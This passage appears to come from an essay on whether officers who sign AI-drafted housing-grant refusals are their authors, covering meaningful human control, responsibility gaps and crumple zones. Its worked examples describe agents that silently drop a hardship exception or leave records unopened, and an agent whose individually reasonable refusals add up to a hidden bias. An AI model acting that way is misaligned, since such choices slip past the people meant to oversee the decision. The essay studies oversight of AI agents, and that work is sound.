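| Search for income by address | Coordinating agent | No |
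| Leave the population register unopened | Second agent | No |
| Count the son's wage | Third agent | Only if the draft breaks down the total |
| Drop the hardship exception | Coordinating agent | No |
| Conclude that 2,310 exceeds 2,100 | Third agent | Yes |
| Word the reasons | Third agent | Yes |
| Send the refusal | The officer | Yes |

Legally, the whole refusal is the municipality's act, including the consequences of not opening the register. But an officer who reads every word of the draft may have judged only two of the agents' seven choices.

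A log would give the officer access to most of the others, but the officer doesn't need the whole log. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that whoever authorises an action needs access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to change, limit or refuse the action, but need not reconstruct every operation of the model. For the grant, a list of the records the agents opened or left unopened and the outcomes they dropped might be enough. Even a perfect log helps only if someone uses it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that disclosure can reveal that AI was involved, but cannot determine who understands, endorses and answers for the judgment.

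### Five conditions and their counterexamples

Five conditions for authorship seem plausible. On this view, a signer is the author of a decision if the signer:

1. has the legal power to make it
2. could really have decided otherwise
3. grasps the facts that settle it
4. endorses the reasons it gives
5. can answer for it without the machine

None of these is enough alone, and some people who are clearly authors would fail one of them.

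Legal power makes a decision official, but it doesn't by itself make the decision someone's own. The mayor who signed two hundred refusals had legal power but judged none of the cases. The retired inspector did judge his case, though he could no longer issue a binding decision. Legal power is on the list of conditions only because there is no binding act to author without it.

A reviewer needs more than a "reject" button to have a real ability to decide otherwise. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which is about companies that use AI agents, says that reviewers need time, criteria, access to evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct an output. An officer could have all of these and still approve a draft without looking at it. Someone can also be the author of a decision without having had any alternative, a point the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made in 1969 with cases like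 this one. Suppose the municipality has secretly set its system to turn any grant to this applicant into a refusal. The officer studies the file and refuses for good reasons, so the secret setting never operates. The applicant could not have got the grant, but the refusal is still the officer's own, because authorship depends on how the officer actually reached the decision. The ability to decide otherwise still matters in practice, because people who know they can't change a result tend to stop thinking about it.

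An officer can grasp the decisive facts without using them. Suppose the applicant is the officer's neighbour. The officer knows that her son has left, but approves the day's drafts in one batch and never notices her name. If an officer examines a forged payslip carefully and accepts it as genuine, the officer is still the author of the mistaken decision. The condition should therefore require a judgment about the decisive facts based on evidence, but the judgment need not be correct. Decisive facts are those that would have changed the outcome if they had been different. An officer who relies on the draft to identify them may check only the payslips, which are both genuine and add up to 2,310 euros, and miss that the refusal is wrong because of where the son lives.

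Many professionals seem to mean that they endorse the reasons when they call AI-assisted work their own. A solo attorney quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) says, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it". But an officer could find a paragraph about hardship convincing and rewrite it without opening the applicant's letter, in which case the agent would still be the one that assessed her debts. An officer can also be the author of an outcome without endorsing the stated reasons. If the officer refuses because the application was late but leaves the agent's paragraph about income in the refusal letter, the refusal rests on the officer's judgment, but the letter misleads the applicant about what she has to contest.

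*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) emphasises the ability to answer for creative work, and takes authors to be people who can defend, revise or retract what they have made. Meeting this condition does not show that someone authored an official decision, because a successor can defend a colleague's refusal from the file without having judged the case. The condition can also be too strict, since an officer who decided carefully two years ago may remember nothing and need the notes. Answering "without the machine" should therefore allow the officer to use notes and evidence, but not to ask the agent why the municipality refused, because the answer would again be the agent's.

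Even together, the five conditions don't require the approval to depend on the officer's judgment. Suppose an officer approves the refusal unread on Monday and studies the file for an hour on Thursday, after the applicant complains. By Thursday evening the officer may meet all five conditions, but that work had no effect on Monday's refusal. The conditions have to hold when the officer approves, and the approval has to depend on them. One can test this by imagining that the payslips had added up to 1,900 euros and the draft had still given 2,310. An officer who checks payslips would have stopped the refusal, while one who only clicks would have sent it.

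### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies a similar test to machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted humans to keep such control but nobody had explained in detail what it was. The paper bases its account on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

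Their tracking condition requires a system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so getting the right answer is not enough. They describe an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but someone worked out that it was detecting snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A housing agent that had learned to refuse applicants from certain streets could do equally well on old cases.

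The tracing condition requires at least one human designer or user of the system both to be able to understand what it does and to recognize that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. A municipality can easily end up in the same position, because the supplier knows what kinds of errors its agents make, while the officer expects the blame.

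Neither condition requires a human decision shortly before each act. The reasons a system tracks can also be those of designers or legislators, not only the operator's. A municipality could therefore have meaningful human control over eighty refusals that no officer has read, if the agents follow the grant scheme and the head of housing understands their limits and accepts responsibility for them.

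Walton (2026) objects in *The Decision No One Authored* that a decision can be under this kind of control and still have no author. In Walton's example, a firm buys a system that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, the system follows the firm's stated aims, and people at the firm understand how it works. But nobody there decided that this was the right measure of merit. A defender of the original account could reply that the system must respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, so a biased measure fails the tracking condition. Walton answers that someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant, and the tracking condition does not require that anyone has decided this.

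That answer is convincing where no person made the choice, as when the coordinating agent treated the application as a question of income. It does not apply to the income limit, which the council debated and set. Walton's account allows for this. It holds that authorship requires judgment about a system's ends and standards, the verification and acceptance of its output, and the final form. People can settle the ends and standards once, far from the individual case, but the rest has to happen each time. Others can then adopt those standards, although buying a product does not count as adopting the standards inside it. If a supplier's default treats everyone with income at an address as one household, the municipality has adopted that definition only when someone with the authority has considered and accepted it.

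Walton's example of success is a physician who signs notes an AI drafted. Her profession set the standards, and she checks each note against what happened in the room. She has a large advantage over the housing officer because she was there, whereas most of what the officer knows about an applicant comes from the file the agents assembled.

### Gaps, crowds and crumple zones

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. People are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can choose freely among alternatives. When a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so neither meets these conditions. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He rejected the idea of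 having an expert verify each diagnosis, because anyone who could supply an expert for every machine would not need the machines.

Municipalities that use AI drafts face a version of this problem, since an officer must repeat some of the inquiry to know the facts but saves no time by repeating all of it. The problem is less severe for them because they do have experts, and checking often takes much less time than drafting. Looking up one address in the population register might take a minute. Matthias also thought supervision impossible when a machine has an informational advantage over its operator. The agents had that advantage over the officer, who could not see which records they had left unopened. A log would remove much of it.

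According to Walton, Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to include new technologies. Walton also reports that Peter Königs thinks the gap's defenders have not specified when it would arise. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that agentic AI has any agency of its own and describes it as delegated human agency, so that responsibility always stays with humans.

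Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, expect too many responsible people rather than too few. They argue that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so the person who instructs an agent and the company that built it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The person who instructs it must explain and justify the result even if they were not at fault. David Shoemaker's theory seems to rule this out, because it makes people answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier chance to take precautions is such an opportunity, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Being answerable does not make a person blameworthy, since they may have a good justification or excuse.

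This is a good reply to the worry that an applicant will have nobody to ask, though in public law that worry was never very serious, because the municipality has to defend the refusal whoever drafted it. But the reply does not supply the missing author, because the head of housing may owe the applicant an explanation without ever having heard of her son.

The person nearest the decision may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The press blamed human error, although managers had ignored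 a recurring fault for weeks. In aviation, American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, however much of the flight the computers control. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives a similar role to the person who remains solely responsible for an AI-assisted decision.

The human operator does not always become a crumple zone. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and not the technicians. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public. Wrongful refusals also come to light slowly, which might protect the housing officer. But the municipality's records contain the officer's name and the time of the click, so an investigator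 would have someone to blame before anyone had examined the agents.

Walton thinks the idea of a crumple zone needs extending, because Elish's operators had too little control, whereas the recruiter has plenty but has exercised no judgment. In Walton's view, blame then falls on the most junior person, who is the easiest to replace. *The Integrator Advantage* concludes that a company that expects people to review outputs must equip them to do it, because otherwise they are "formally responsible but practically powerless". The housing officer has both problems, since a reject button gives only some control and five and a half minutes leave little time for judgment.

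Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a fairer way to allocate blame. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, and may be responsible for a later collision if they skipped that check. By analogy, an officer who knows that nobody could review eighty drafts a day should say so. If the managers keep the workload anyway, they are mainly responsible for the unread refusals.

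### If the agent always agrees with the officer

Suppose that in blind tests the agent reaches the same conclusion as the officer in 995 of 1,000 cases. Reviewing each draft would do little for accuracy, and could reduce it if the officer overturned more correct drafts than wrong ones. Review may still serve a purpose other than accuracy.

But an agent can predict the officer's judgment on a case without the officer having made one. A man who knows his wife's politics could fill in her ballot exactly as she would have, and she would still not have decided how to vote. If she had told him to vote for the Greens in every election, the vote would rest on her judgment, because her instruction settled it. An agent that matches the officer's past decisions has no such instruction to follow when a case raises a new question.

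The record is also weakest as evidence about unusual cases. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that regulators can't simply treat agents like a company's staff, because agents are less predictable and don't reach decisions the way people do. An officer who knows a colleague's habits has some idea of when that colleague will go wrong. Walton argues that an agent's good record makes it reasonable to stop checking, including in cases the record doesn't cover. At eighty drafts a day, an error rate of 0.5% still means about two wrong decisions in a working week.

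The agent should follow the grant scheme, and the signing officer's reasons matter only so far as they are a good reading of it. If an officer is needlessly suspicious of applicants who borrow from relatives, an agent that copies the officer will be suspicious too.

Case-by-case review has its own weakness, since it can miss patterns across decisions. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence and declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but could not see it from any single refusal. The same could happen with grants. Each refusal for lack of proof of debt might be defensible, while nearly all of them fall on families who borrow from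 relatives and have no bank statements as proof.

Baum and colleagues therefore want people to control agents mainly through a "normative agenda", a written set of purposes, limits, considerations and conditions for calling in a human. For housing grants, it could forbid any refusal until an agent has opened the population register, state that private loans count as debts, and require that every letter mentioning a death go to an officer. People would regularly inspect the results and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues concede that this can produce documents that look like control but change nothing. Their account also covers only a single human supervisor, whereas a municipality is an institution in which several people share the supervision.

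So if an agent is reliable enough, the municipality may not need to review each case to keep the agent under control. But an officer must still review each refusal if the municipality wants to present it as that officer's own judgment.

### Authorship of the rule and of the case

People can author a decision by deciding the case or by deciding the instructions that settle it. An Austrian authority that approves a fixed program is deciding the instructions, so it can have determining influence over the results.

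Someone who writes general instructions for an agent can defensibly claim authorship of the resulting decisions when the instructions leave nothing to weigh and the facts are not in dispute. That person also needs the legal power to make rules. A housing officer who writes "treat private loans as unproven" into an agent's instructions has in effect changed the scheme, which is usually the council's job. Even an income limit leaves nothing to weigh only if somebody has defined whose income counts. In the case of the son, the rule was clear, but it was unclear who counted as part of the household.

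An instruction to take account of hardship leaves almost everything undecided, so the person who wrote it is not the author of the refusals that follow. Someone has to judge each case. The same is true when the outcome depends on whether a person is telling the truth, as in many asylum claims, or on weighing a larger home against a neighbour's loss of light, and when the law or the parties have chosen a particular person to decide, such as an arbitrator. Each regulation also needs someone to judge it, even though it binds thousands of people. An official who tells an AI system to rescind half of an agency's rules has not judged whether any one of them should go.

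Many schemes contain both sorts of decision, and an authority can divide them. If the agent has to recognise which cases need a human, it can miss a letter that mentions a bereavement only indirectly. The municipality could use a cruder but safer test and send an officer every refusal in which the applicant has written anything beyond the required form. Grants are easier to leave to general instructions than refusals, because a mistaken grant costs public money but doesn't deprive an applicant of something she was entitled to.

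### Three versions of the grant officer

The conditions give different results for three officers who each receive the draft refusing the woman whose son has moved out. The first just clicks to sign it, the second checks the decisive fact before signing, and the third decides the case before reading the draft.

| | Clicks | Checks the decisive fact | Decides before reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has legal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
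| Could decide otherwise | Only on paper | Yes, on the point checked | Yes |
| Grasps the decisive facts | No | Yes, if it is the right fact | As far as the evidence goes |
| Endorses the stated reasons | No | Yes | Only after comparing them |
| Can answer without the machine | No | Yes, on the point checked | Yes |

The officer who clicks is not the author of the refusal, and would not have been even if it had been correct, because they would still have clicked if the payslips had shown a different figure.

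When a refusal is based on an income limit, the officer who checks the decisive fact is usually its author, but this case is harder. If the officer sees the same address on both payslips and wrongly concludes that the son still lives there, the mistake and the refusal are both the officer's own, as the refusal would be if a payslip were forged. But if the officer adds up the wages without ever considering who belongs to the household, the agents have decided the only question that affected the result. To avoid this, the officer has to know the scheme well enough to ask what could reverse the result without relying on the draft to raise that question.

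The officer who decides before reading the draft has the strongest claim to authorship. They read the applicant's letter, notice the debts and consider the hardship exception that the coordinating agent dropped. If the draft then reaches a different result, the officer can change their mind and remain the author, as long as they check the point that persuaded them. If they switch because the agent is usually right, the decision is no longer theirs. They must also correct the draft letter if its reasons differ from their own.

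Deciding before reading the draft does not help when records are missing from the file. If the officer can search the population register, they can find out that the son has left and that the applicant's income is 250 euros below the limit. If they have only the two payslips and the letter, they may add up the same wages, decide that the debts do not amount to hardship, and refuse the grant.
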